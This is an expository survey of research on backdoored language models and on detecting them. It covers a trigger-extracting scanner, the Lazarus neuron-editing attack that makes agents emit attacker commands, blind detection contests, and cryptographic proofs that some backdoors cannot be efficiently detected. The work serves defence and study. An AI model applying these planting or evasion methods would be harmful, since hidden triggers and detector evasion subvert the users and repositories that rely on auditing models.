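A scanner that Microsoft published in February 2026 does address the detection game. It examines a dormant model without prior information about the trigger or the behaviour the attacker wants. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner, which relies on the observation that backdoored language models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they learned from. With suitable prompting, a model will often reproduce these examples in full, including the trigger.

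Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the procedure. The scanner first prompts the model to produce fragments of its training data. It then picks out recurring pieces of text and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention to itself, almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. It also makes the output much less varied. For example, a model could normally answer a request for a poem about joy in many ways, but if it has a fixed malicious reply, the trigger makes it give that reply instead. Finally, the scanner ranks the candidates.

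The search is easier because these backdoors also respond to inexact versions of their triggers. In some models, a single token (a word or piece of a word) from the trigger was enough, so the scanner can succeed without recovering the exact string.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors, or 88%, and raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. With so few clean ones, a 95% one-sided bound still allows a false positive rate of up to about 21%:

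$$1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

A repository that hosts thousands of models would need a much tighter figure before it could act on every alarm.

Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. Backdoors that make a model write insecure code are harder to detect, since there are many ways to write insecure code. For these backdoors, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models. Microsoft also found that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their own models.

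A trigger that depends on meaning is harder for the scanner to find, because there may be no recurring string to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 samples from the model without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, and that sample, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, would not have activated it. They tested the scanner's premise but not the full scanner, which prompts the model with markers from its chat format. Their own scoring method ranked the question second among the 512 samples, with meaningless strings of numbers first and third.

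Triggers of this kind are hard to find even for defenders who know what the attacker wants the model to do. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the malicious action to the circumstances that would provoke it, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark study, covers a wider range of attacks, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

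### Lazarus: missed by benchmarks, visible in the weights

Microsoft's scanner is designed for models that have learned from poisoned data. An attacker who edits weights directly may leave the scanner little to extract. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues demonstrated such an attack, Lazarus, in *Lazare, veni foras*. Lazarus rewrites fewer than ten neurons that are almost inactive in normal use. When the trigger appears, those neurons make the model write a short command of the attacker's choosing. If the model is running as an agent with permission to execute commands on a computer, that command can download and run a much longer program.

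The researchers edited seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for working in a computer's command line, so that a trigger would make it write a harmless command that prints a line of text. The edited models wrote the full command in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases, and the researchers found no case in which one wrote it without the trigger. These figures come from checking what the models would write next in recorded sessions, not from agents acting freely.

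The change was hard to detect from ordinary benchmark scores. The clean version of a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, solved 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, while two edited versions solved 37 each. With one attempt per task, a gap of four tasks could easily arise by chance. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, the clean model got 65.8% of its answers right, and the edited versions got 65.4% and 65.8%.

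Zeng and colleagues then looked for ways to detect their own backdoor, which most attack papers do not do. They first used two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as auditors. In each session, the auditor received one model and had up to two hours to inspect its weights and run it, with no original version for comparison and no information about the attack. The auditor had to label the model "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

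| Auditor | Models examined | Tampered | Clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

When only a verdict of "tampered" counted as an alarm, Astra had an advantage of about 0.72 and Opus 5.5 had one of about 0.54. Both rarely called an unedited model tampered. They were much less useful for confirming that a model was clean. Astra never called any model clean, and Opus 5.5 called 47 of the edited models clean, about two in five.

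The AI auditors knew nothing about Lazarus, but the second detector was adapted to it. This detector used a simple classifier to combine five measurements. Zeng and colleagues took two from the auditors' approach, both of which identify neurons whose weights are unusually large or small compared with others in the same layer. They derived the other three from their knowledge of how the attack works. For instance, an edited neuron has to push the output strongly towards one particular token, so its outgoing weights tend to line up with that token.

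This classifier flagged 32 of 35 edited models that it had not trained on and 3 of 31 unedited ones, an advantage of about 0.82. Used alone, the measurements from the auditors' approach flagged just as many edited models, but also 32% of the unedited ones. Adding what the researchers knew about the attack cut the false-alarm rate to 10%.

So Lazarus is detectable, even though benchmarks did not detect it. Zeng and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they recommend that model repositories audit weights. How well the audit would work in a repository is much less certain. The 114 edited models come from only three base models and two types of trigger, with 19 variants of each combination. The researchers split them at random for training and testing, so nearly every edited model in the test set had very similar models in the training set.

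The unedited models were also a mixed group of public releases, while every edited model came from one of the same three base models. The classifier may partly have learned to recognise those three. Testing it on many fine-tuned versions of them without backdoors would show whether it had. A repository would also mostly be scanning models of this kind.

Even if the rates held up, the classifier would flag about one clean model in ten, which is too many for a large repository. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security (*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*) that reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison.

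Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, raised the further objection in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* that catching experimental edits doesn't establish reliable detection of "an attacker designing around the scanner". He is right, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their classifier only on the family of edits they had studied. But his objection concerns the defence, and one successful detector is enough to show that the published attack is detectable. Showing that the detector would protect a repository would require testing it against attackers who adapt to it, which Zeng and colleagues did not do.

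### Blind tests: the TrojAI rounds

In most attack papers, the same people plant the backdoor, choose the detectors and decide how to run them. In a blind test, separate teams build the detectors, and the organisers don't tell them which models have backdoors.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a long series of such tests in its TrojAI programme. It announced the programme in 2019 and began work in 2020. An extension in 2022 added more kinds of AI and the task of removing backdoors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the entrants' detectors on models it kept hidden and published the results on a leaderboard. The rounds moved from image classifiers to text, reinforcement learning and finally large language models.

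For the first full round, NIST released 1,000 labelled image classifiers, half of them with backdoors, for teams to develop their methods on. The teams therefore knew what sorts of network and trigger to expect, but not which of the hidden models had backdoors. A good score in such a round shows that a detector can recognise new examples of a familiar kind of backdoor when its developers have had labelled examples to work with, which an attacker outside the contest would not supply.

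Reese and colleagues report that two strategies emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on smaller models when reference models were available for comparison. It was much less effective on large and complex networks, where the traces of the backdoor were too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, needs far more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

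In the Lazarus results, by contrast, inspecting the weights worked on models with up to 31 billion parameters, probably because the attackers planted the backdoors differently. Training on poisoned data changes many weights by small amounts, whereas Lazarus changes a few neurons by a lot. The small changes are harder to see in a larger model, but a few extreme neurons can stand out in a layer of any width.

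Success in one round also did little to predict success in the next. Reese and colleagues found that a technique for image models often failed on language models, and that teams needed to do much new work whenever the domain changed. The whole series is hard to summarise in a single detection rate, because each rate applies only to one kind of model and one set of backdoors, and even the winning teams could not carry their rates over to others.

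### Contests on evasion and on finding triggers

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022, included an evasive track that tested undetectability more directly. In the main track, entrants received networks labelled as clean or backdoored and had to classify others whose labels the organisers kept secret. In the evasive track, entrants acted as attackers. They received clean networks and a list of requirements for their backdoors, and submitted backdoored networks meant to be hard to tell from clean ones.

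The organisers' server checked that each backdoor worked. It then trained a detector on the submitted networks and on clean ones that the entrants had never seen, and scored the entrants by how badly the detector did. This is close to the right test for a claim of undetectability, because the detector learns from examples of the attack it has to catch. The test's weakness is that entrants could prepare for a known type of detector. A human defender who could study the submissions and then try a different method would be harder to evade.

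The 2023 edition moved to language models and changed the task. The organisers gave entrants the outputs the attacker wanted and asked them to find the triggers that produced those outputs. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report that the best entries reached a recall of only about 0.16, where recall measures how closely the submitted triggers matched the planted ones. A simple baseline that sampled plausible sentences did about as well. Entrants could much more easily find other texts that produced the same outputs. These texts worked like natural trojans, but finding them did not reveal the planted triggers.

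At SaTML 2024, a conference on secure machine learning, the organisers of another contest gave entrants five language models trained to refuse harmful requests. Each model had a secret trigger, a string that switched the refusals off, and entrants searched for these strings. The organisers added each entrant's strings to requests and ranked the entrants by how harmful the models' answers became. *Finding Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Aligned LLMs* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) reports that no entry did better than the planted triggers, though the best came fairly close.

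The leading teams had help that a defender would rarely get. The five models came from the same base model but had different triggers, so a token whose internal representation differed sharply between models was a good candidate for part of a trigger. Entrants also knew that every model had a backdoor. Because the contest included no clean models, its results can't be used to calculate a false positive rate or an advantage in the detection game. They show that people can get close to some triggers when they know a model has one.

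### What cases from the field can add

The public record of real attacks is limited evidence of whether backdoors can escape detection, because it contains only the backdoors that somebody found. A backdoor that nobody triggers causes no incident, and one that does fire may look like an ordinary mistake by the model. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has not observed any attackers using Lazarus, but such attacks could have gone unnoticed.

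Suppose that 50 backdoored models are in circulation, and that each has a 1% chance of being found, independently of the others. The probability that nobody has found any of them is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

If there were no backdoored models, the probability of an empty record would be 1, so an empty record is only about 1.7 times as likely with none as with fifty. If the backdoors were undetectable, so that each had no chance of being found, the record would be empty whether there were none or thousands.

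The known cases are also a biased sample. Zeng and colleagues recount that in 2023, researchers at Mithril Security edited a language model to state a particular falsehood, uploaded it to Hugging Face and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks. The public knows about that model because the researchers announced what they had done, which an attacker would not do. The backdoors that defenders discover without such help are probably the ones that were easiest to find.

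## Proofs that no efficient detector exists

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient detector exists for particular kinds of network, even if the detector can read every weight. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

### Train, Backdoor and Activate

The formal definition uses three algorithms. *Train*, the honest training procedure, takes examples from a data source and returns a classifier $h$, which for simplicity answers either +1 or −1. *Backdoor*, the attacker's version, takes examples from the same source and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key. *Activate* takes an input $x$ and the key, and returns a nearby input $x'$ on which the backdoored classifier gives the opposite answer, so that $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$.

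The backdoor is undetectable if, for every source of data and every efficient detector $A$,

$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = \text{"backdoored"}] - \Pr[A(h) = \text{"backdoored"}]\right| \le \text{negl}(n)$$

The two probabilities are the detector's true and false positive rates, so the left-hand side is its advantage in the detection game. The number $n$ measures the size of the problem, and $\text{negl}(n)$ is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below every fixed power of $1/n$. The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, depending on $A$'s access.

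To be undetectable, a backdoored model must be about as accurate as an honest one. A detector can measure accuracy efficiently, so a noticeable drop would help it tell the two apart. For the same reason, triggered inputs must be extremely rare in ordinary data.

### A backdoor that queries cannot find

Hiding a backdoor from someone who can only send queries is fairly easy. In a simple introductory example, Goldwasser and colleagues add a component that checks each input for a secret pattern of $n$ bits. Any given input matches the pattern with probability $2^{-n}$, so a detector that makes $q$ queries finds a match with probability at most $q/2^n$. With 128 bits and a billion queries, that bound is about $3 \times 10^{-30}$. The argument needs no unproved assumption, but anyone who reads the weights or sees enough triggered inputs can learn the pattern and use it.

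Their main black-box construction replaces the pattern with a digital signature. The backdoored classifier treats an input as a message $m$, an answer $y$ and a possible signature $\sigma$:

$$\tilde h(m, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (m, y) \\ h(m, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The backdoored classifier can differ from the original only on inputs with a valid signature. A detector that tells the two apart by querying them would therefore have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure.

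The construction works for any classifier. It uses a signature scheme, and secure ones exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Quanta Magazine notes that all cryptographic protocols rely on one-way functions, so querying the classifier cannot reveal the backdoor as long as any cryptography is possible.

Anyone who reads the weights can still find the signature checker, which honest training would practically never produce. Goldwasser and colleagues tried to make the checker less conspicuous by writing it as a four-layer network. They thought this would look more natural than an arbitrary program, but could not prove that it was hidden. They also considered obfuscation, a cryptographic way of scrambling a program so that nobody can understand it, but judged its standard guarantee too weak to solve the problem directly.

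### Hiding a direction in random weights

A backdoor is undetectable in the white-box sense only if the model's weights look like the result of honest training. A proof therefore requires a training procedure that produces weights with a known distribution when it is followed honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues chose random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007.

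A network of this type has one hidden layer with $m$ units. For each unit, the trainer draws a vector $g_i$ of $d$ weights from the standard Gaussian distribution $N(0, I)$, in which every coordinate independently follows a bell curve with variance 1. The trainer also draws a random offset $b_i$ between 0 and 1. On an input $x$, the unit computes

$$\phi_i(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

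where $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. These random numbers never change. Training only chooses the output weights $w_i$, and the network answers with the sign of $\sum_i w_i \phi_i(x)$.

The attacker follows this procedure faithfully, except that the vectors $g_i$ come from a different distribution, known as Gaussian pancakes. From almost every direction it looks like the same round cloud of points. Along one secret direction, however, the points lie in thin, evenly spaced layers. For a secret vector $s$, which serves as the key, every $g_i$ satisfies

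$$\langle g_i, s\rangle \approx k_i + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for some whole number $k_i$.

Activate adds $s$ to the input. This shifts the angle inside each cosine by a whole number of turns plus half a turn, which reverses the sign of the cosine. Suppose $\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i = 0.1$, so the unit outputs $\cos 36° \approx 0.81$. If $\langle g_i, s\rangle = 2.5$, the triggered input gives $\cos 936° = \cos 216° \approx -0.81$. Every hidden unit's output changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, and the network gives the opposite answer.

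This works for almost any output weights, so the customer can specify how they are trained, even by a method designed to resist adversarial examples. The only condition is that the weighted sum is not too close to zero, because the layers have some thickness and the flips are slightly inexact.

### Turning a detector into a solver

Suppose somebody has an efficient detector for this backdoor. They could then use it to tell Gaussian pancakes from a plain Gaussian, as follows.

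1. Take $m$ vectors that come either all from $N(0, I)$ or all from the pancakes, with an unknown secret $s$.
2. Use them as the hidden weights $g_1, \dots, g_m$, draw the offsets at random and train the output weights honestly.
3. Give the finished network to the detector. If it answers "clean", say that the vectors came from the plain Gaussian. If it answers "backdoored", say that they came from the pancakes.

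The second step does what Train does when the vectors are plain Gaussian, and what Backdoor does when they are pancake vectors. The procedure is therefore right exactly as often as the detector is, and it is efficient if the detector is, because training is efficient. So if no efficient algorithm can tell the two sources apart, no efficient detector exists.

These steps don't require knowing the key $s$, because the attacker uses it only to generate the hidden weights and to trigger the backdoor. If the attacker also used it to adjust the output weights, the second step would no longer reproduce the attack, and this proof would fail.

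The evidence that the two sources are hard to tell apart comes from Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*. They introduced a problem called continuous learning with errors, or CLWE. Each sample consists of a Gaussian vector $y$ and a number $z$ between 0 and 1. Either $z$ is completely random, or

$$z = \gamma\langle y, u\rangle + \text{noise} \pmod 1$$

for a secret vector $u$ of length 1, where "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part. The task is to say which. If one keeps only the samples in which $z$ is close to one chosen value, the remaining vectors $y$ lie in layers about $1/\gamma$ apart, which are the pancakes. Goldwasser and colleagues chose the value ½, so that adding the key flips the cosines.

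Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for CLWE in $n$ dimensions, with $\gamma$ at least $2\sqrt n$, would yield an efficient quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on every lattice. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. A typical problem is to estimate the distance from the origin to the nearest other grid point, to within a factor that grows only polynomially with the dimension. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of such problems to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

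*Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) gives a reduction that doesn't need a quantum computer and starts from ordinary learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving noisy linear equations. Much of lattice-based cryptography is built on LWE, so an efficient detector for the backdoor would also be a way to attack that cryptography.

### Spectral methods and detectors not yet invented

Spectral methods, which look for a direction of unusual variance, fail here because dividing a bell curve into many closely spaced layers hardly changes its variance. Bruna and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds the secret direction from the variances and correlations of the samples, but its running time grows like $e^{\gamma^2}$. In 100 dimensions, $\gamma$ must be at least 20, so $e^{\gamma^2}$ is at least $e^{400}$, which is more than $10^{173}$.

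They also proved, without any hardness assumption, that no statistical query algorithm can tell the pancakes from a plain Gaussian with polynomially many queries. Such algorithms learn about the samples only through averages, as many familiar methods do. The result doesn't cover other algorithms, and for those the proof needs the lattice assumption.

The reduction uses only the detector's answers, not how it reaches them, so the theorem covers detectors that nobody has invented yet. It also covers a defender who has read the paper, made thousands of backdoored networks with other keys and trained a meta-classifier on them, provided that the whole effort takes polynomial time. An adaptive test, by contrast, can only show that a particular team tried this approach and failed to find a detector.

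A wider network doesn't help the defender either, even though each hidden unit provides another sample and more samples normally make a pattern easier to find. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) points out that the reduction from lattice problems works for any number of samples.

The proof depends on the noise, however. Bruna and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for CLWE without noise, in which the layers would be infinitely thin. If an attacker made the layers perfectly sharp, so that every cosine flipped exactly, the proof would no longer apply.

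The theorem also limits attempts to certify that a classifier is robust, meaning that it has no adversarial examples. Suppose an honest training method always produces robust classifiers, and an attacker has an undetectable backdoor for it. Every input to the backdoored classifier then has an adversarial example nearby. An efficient test that distinguished robust classifiers from non-robust ones would detect the backdoor, so no such test can exist for that training method. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness.

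### The same argument with sparse PCA

Goldwasser and colleagues give a second white-box construction, for a network whose hidden units compute $\text{ReLU}(\langle g_i, x\rangle)$. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network averages its hidden units and outputs +1 if the average exceeds a threshold.

An honest trainer draws each $g_i$ from $N(0, I)$, while the attacker draws it from

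$$N(0,\; I + \theta v v^\top)$$

Here $v$ is a secret vector of length 1 with only $k$ nonzero coordinates. The formula describes a distribution with variance $1 + \theta$ along $v$ and variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to $v$. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of $v$ to the input. The hidden weights vary more along $v$, so the hidden units respond more strongly and push the average above the threshold.

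The reduction is the same as for the pancakes, except that the honestly trained part is a threshold instead of the output weights. A good detector would therefore solve sparse PCA, which is assumed to be hard because planted clique is assumed to be hard.

Spectral methods look for directions with extra variance, so the attacker has to keep $\theta$ small. For a network with about as many hidden units as inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues require only that $\theta$ stay below a constant. This condition is too loose. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, $v$ is spread evenly over ten coordinates, and $\theta = 1$. The weights then have a variance of 1.1 in those ten coordinates and 1 in all the others. With 10,000 units, the standard error of each estimated variance is about 0.014. The variances in the ten coordinates are about seven standard errors above the others, so a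 defender could find them by calculating the variance of the weights in each coordinate.

Choudhary and colleagues give a tighter condition. With $t$ samples in $d$ dimensions, they require $\theta$ to be much smaller than $k\sqrt{\log d / t}$, which is about 0.30 in this example. This bound falls as the number of samples grows, so extra hidden units help the defender here, unlike with the pancakes.

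### Why the proofs need an assumption

An unconditional proof of either white-box theorem would also prove that P ≠ NP. In a Fourier network, for example, a defender who guesses the secret $s$ can check it quickly by computing $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ for every hidden unit and seeing whether all the results are close to half-integers. If the network has enough units, a vector that passes this check almost never exists unless an attacker planted one. If P equalled NP, the defender could therefore detect the backdoor by searching efficiently for such a vector.

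P is the class of problems that an efficient algorithm can solve, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions an efficient algorithm can check. If P = NP, the defender could efficiently find $s$ whenever it existed, and the backdoor would be detectable. So proving without assumptions that the backdoor is undetectable would also prove that P ≠ NP.

The same holds for any backdoor that a slow detector could find but an efficient one could not. The honest and backdoored models then form two distributions that are far apart, and efficient algorithms can sample from both but cannot distinguish them. Oded Goldreich showed in 1990 that such pairs exist only if one-way functions do, and if one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP. The statistically undetectable backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues avoids this obstacle because its two distributions nearly coincide.

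The lattice assumption is much better supported than the planted clique assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues note that cryptographers examined the lattice problems extensively while choosing new encryption standards to withstand quantum computers. According to *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation*, these encryption systems rest on the standard assumption that LWE resists even sub-exponential algorithms, which can run for far longer than polynomial time.

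The planted clique problem can be solved in less than exponential time. If $n$ party guests know one another at random, the largest group of mutual acquaintances rarely has more than about $2\log_2 n$ members. A defender can therefore detect a larger planted group by checking every group slightly above this size. For 1,000 guests this means checking groups of about 20 people, and there are some $3 \times 10^{41}$ of them, too many to check in practice. But the number of groups grows roughly like $n^{2\log_2 n}$, which is called quasi-polynomial growth and is faster than any polynomial but much slower than exponential. A proof based on planted clique therefore can't rule out a detector that runs in quasi-polynomial time.

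### Where the guarantee runs out

Both white-box constructions apply to networks with one hidden layer, whose hidden weights keep their initial random values. Most modern networks have many layers and adjust all their weights during training. Quanta Magazine notes that training all the weights could erase a pattern hidden in the initial randomness. Later work on deep networks had to find other ways to control the distribution of the weights.

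The theorems are also asymptotic, so they describe only what happens as the network grows. Cryptographers who deploy an encryption scheme estimate how long the best known attack would take at a given key length. Goldwasser and colleagues give no such estimate for their networks.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072 coordinates. The Fourier construction lets the attacker restrict the trigger to a few of them, for instance the square root of the total, or about 55. The hidden pattern then lies entirely in those coordinates, so its security rests on lattice problems in only 55 dimensions, which ordinary computers can solve. This doesn't give the defender a detector, because the reduction turns detectors into lattice algorithms and not the other way round, but the theorem provides no real assurance at this size. The attacker could make the lattice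 problem harder by spreading the trigger over more coordinates, but that would change more of the image.

The guarantee also ends once the defender sees the backdoor in use. A bank that has both the original and the altered version of one loan application can subtract one from the other to get $s$, then check whether $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is close to a half-integer for every hidden unit. The bank's advantage in distinguishing a backdoored model from a clean one then rises from almost 0 to almost 1. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure could have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and impossible for observers to copy.

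### Small advantages add up

For the sparse PCA network, Goldwasser and colleagues claim that every efficient detector has a negligible advantage. Choudhary and colleagues assume only that the advantage is $o(1)$, meaning it tends to zero, perhaps as slowly as $1/\log d$.

The weaker claim is correct, because even a detector that just adds up the squares of all the hidden weights has more than a negligible advantage. With 10,000 inputs, 10,000 hidden units and $\theta = 0.1$, the backdoor raises the expected total by 1,000. The total has a standard deviation of about 14,100, so the detector's advantage is about 0.03. When the numbers of inputs and hidden units are equal, this advantage shrinks only in proportion to $\theta$. To make it negligible, the attacker would have to make $\theta$ negligible too, and would then have almost no extra variance to exploit.

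An advantage too small to matter for one model can be decisive for many. Suppose that a supplier backdoors either all of its models or none, and generates each one independently. A customer has a detector that is right 56% of the time, on clean and backdoored models alike, which is an advantage of 0.12. The customer runs it on 100 models and goes with the majority. The number of correct verdicts averages 56, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.56 \times 0.44} \approx 4.96$. The majority is right if this number exceeds 50, and a coin can settle a tie, so

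$$\Pr(\text{majority correct}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{56 - 50}{4.96}\right) \approx 0.89$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value.

With 1,000 models, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The number of models the customer needs grows as one over the square of the advantage, so if the advantage is negligible, no polynomial number of models is enough. An $o(1)$ bound does not ensure this, so it is a much weaker guarantee for a supplier's whole catalogue than for a single model.

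The calculation holds only if the detector's errors are independent. If the supplier made all 100 models from one original network, the detector might make the same mistake on most of them, and the majority verdict would be less reliable.

### Undetectable but weak

A backdoor can be perfectly hidden and still give its owner little power. Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key's owner can do with the best that any efficient outsider can do, so a strength above one means the key gives its owner an ability that outsiders lack. They report that the CLWE construction has a strength below one, which means an outsider can efficiently do better than the attacker who has the key. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

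The network's geometry may explain this. If an outsider moves the input by a distance of 1 in a random direction, the angle inside each cosine typically changes by about a full turn. The hidden units' new outputs are then almost uncorrelated with the old ones, so the network's answer is likely to be close to a coin toss. An outsider who tries a few such steps will probably find one that changes the answer. The attacker's key is longer than these steps: its length is twice the square root of the number of coordinates it changes, or about 15 in the example with 55 coordinates.

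Goldwasser and colleagues emphasised how small their trigger is compared with naturally occurring adversarial examples, which they put at a distance of about $\sqrt d$. Choi and Wu explain in their notes where that figure comes from. If inputs are strings of $d$ random bits and a classifier gets even 1% of them wrong, almost every input lies within about $\sqrt d$ bit changes of a misclassified one. But this is only an upper limit on how many bits an outsider might have to change, and a particular network can have much closer adversarial examples.

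The honest network must have the same weakness. If an efficient outsider could change the backdoored network's answers but not the honest network's, they could detect the backdoor by trying. The observation by Christ and Gunn is therefore consistent with the undetectability theorem, and it means that even an honest trainer would have given the customer a fragile classifier.

The key also gives the attacker little advantage over an outsider in the sparse PCA network. For an honest network, the average of the hidden units is roughly proportional to the length of the input, so adding almost any long vector pushes the average over the threshold. If the input has length 1 and the attacker adds $\lambda v$, the average rises by a factor of about $\sqrt{1 + \lambda^2(1+\theta)}$. If an outsider adds a vector of length $L$ in a random direction, it rises by a factor of about $\sqrt{1 + L^2}$. The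 outsider can therefore match the attacker with a vector $\sqrt{1+\theta}$ times as long, which is only about 5% longer when $\theta = 0.1$. Increasing $\theta$ would make the key more useful, but it would also make the backdoor easier to detect.

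## Carrying the proofs over to trained networks

The white-box proofs only work if the honest trainer draws the hidden weights from a known distribution and never changes them. Ordinary training adjusts every weight. Without a formula for the resulting distribution, nobody can show that a network built from samples of the hard problem looks like an honestly trained one.

Since 2024, researchers have tried three kinds of proof that avoid this obstacle. Some restrict the honest models to a kind whose distribution is known, some define a clean distribution around one particular trained network, and some establish a weaker property that needs no comparison with honest models. One group has kept ordinary trained networks as the reference and offered a conjecture instead of a theorem.

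### Obfuscated networks and triggers nobody can find

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) relies on indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are equally long and compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. This guarantee alone is not enough, because a backdoored classifier doesn't compute the same function as a clean one. The paper combines obfuscation with other cryptographic tools to plant backdoors that are undetectable even to a defender who reads every weight. The result covers a class of neural networks and language models.

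Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the honest models in this theorem must also contain obfuscated circuits. Otherwise, the presence of such a circuit would reveal which model is backdoored. The theorem therefore does not rule out a simple defence, in which a repository refuses every network that contains an obfuscated circuit. The only honest developers this would exclude are those who obfuscate their models, perhaps to protect a trade secret.

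Obfuscation is also far too inefficient for practical use. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as mainly theoretical, with no demonstration on real-world architectures.

Draguns and colleagues prove a weaker result about their unelicitable backdoors, that no efficient adversary can find a trigger. It concerns only the backdoored model, so it needs no clean reference distribution. For the same reason, it doesn't imply that the backdoor is undetectable, and Eggen and colleagues note that the construction falls short of full white-box undetectability.

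### Noise around a trained network

Choudhary and colleagues start from a trained image classifier and alter only its fully connected layers, which turn the features of an image into a score for each class. Their clean reference is the same classifier with Gaussian noise added to the weights that the attack would alter. The backdoored model has the same kind of noise plus a sparse pattern. The original weights are the same fixed offset in both models, so the models differ only in the way the two clouds of points in sparse PCA differ. The proof therefore doesn't depend on how training produced the original weights.

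Under the theorem, every efficient detector's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, if sparse PCA is hard and the pattern is weak enough compared with the noise. This holds even for a defender who has the original network. That defender can subtract the original weights and see that somebody has changed the network, but shouldn't be able to tell whether the change is only noise or noise plus a backdoor.

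The reference must also be clean. To ensure this, Choudhary and colleagues need a condition on the classifier's margin, the gap between the top two scores. If the noise moves every score by less than half the margin, the top class stays the same. The noisy copy then gives the same answers as the original, so the noise can't have created a backdoor.

The proof has a weaker step when the attack alters several layers. The pattern in one layer depends on random numbers used in the layer before it. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a detector can't exploit this dependence because it can't efficiently recover those numbers. But a detector might find a correlation between the layers without recovering them, and Choudhary and colleagues give no reduction that rules this out.

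Two of the three tested networks, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT), avoid this problem because the attack alters only their final layer. But the tested version of the attack assigns random coefficients to the classes in a way that depends on the secret pattern. Someone who has only sparse PCA samples can't imitate this assignment without knowing the pattern, so the reduction doesn't strictly apply to these two models either.

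### Must the clean models occur naturally?

Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy reference is not a naturally occurring distribution of weights. Developers don't normally add Gaussian noise to the final layers of a trained network before publishing it.

Choudhary and colleagues answer this in their paper by holding that whether a model is backdoored depends only on how it classifies inputs. The noisy copy classifies inputs as the original does, so a sound detector must return the same result for both. A detector that passes the original can then flag the backdoored model only by telling it apart from the noisy copy, which the theorem rules out for efficient detectors. On this view, the noisy models are counterexamples to any proposed detector, whether or not anyone would publish them.

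The argument holds for detectors that are sound in this sense, but an unsound one may be good enough for a defender. A detector that flags any network with this kind of added noise is unsound because it would also flag a harmless noisy copy. But if a repository contains only ordinary trained networks and one backdoored upload, this detector would catch the upload without any false alarms.

The gap is easy to see in symbols. Let $f$ be a naturally trained network, $f'$ the noisy copy and $\tilde f$ the backdoored model. For any detector,

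$$\text{Adv}(\tilde f, f) \;\le\; \text{Adv}(\tilde f, f') + \text{Adv}(f', f)$$

The theorem limits only the first term on the right. Choudhary and colleagues say that the advantage against the noisy copy is nearly the same as against the original, because the two give almost the same answers. That is true for a detector that only sends queries, but one that reads the weights may easily tell the two networks apart, and the theorem doesn't cover that comparison.

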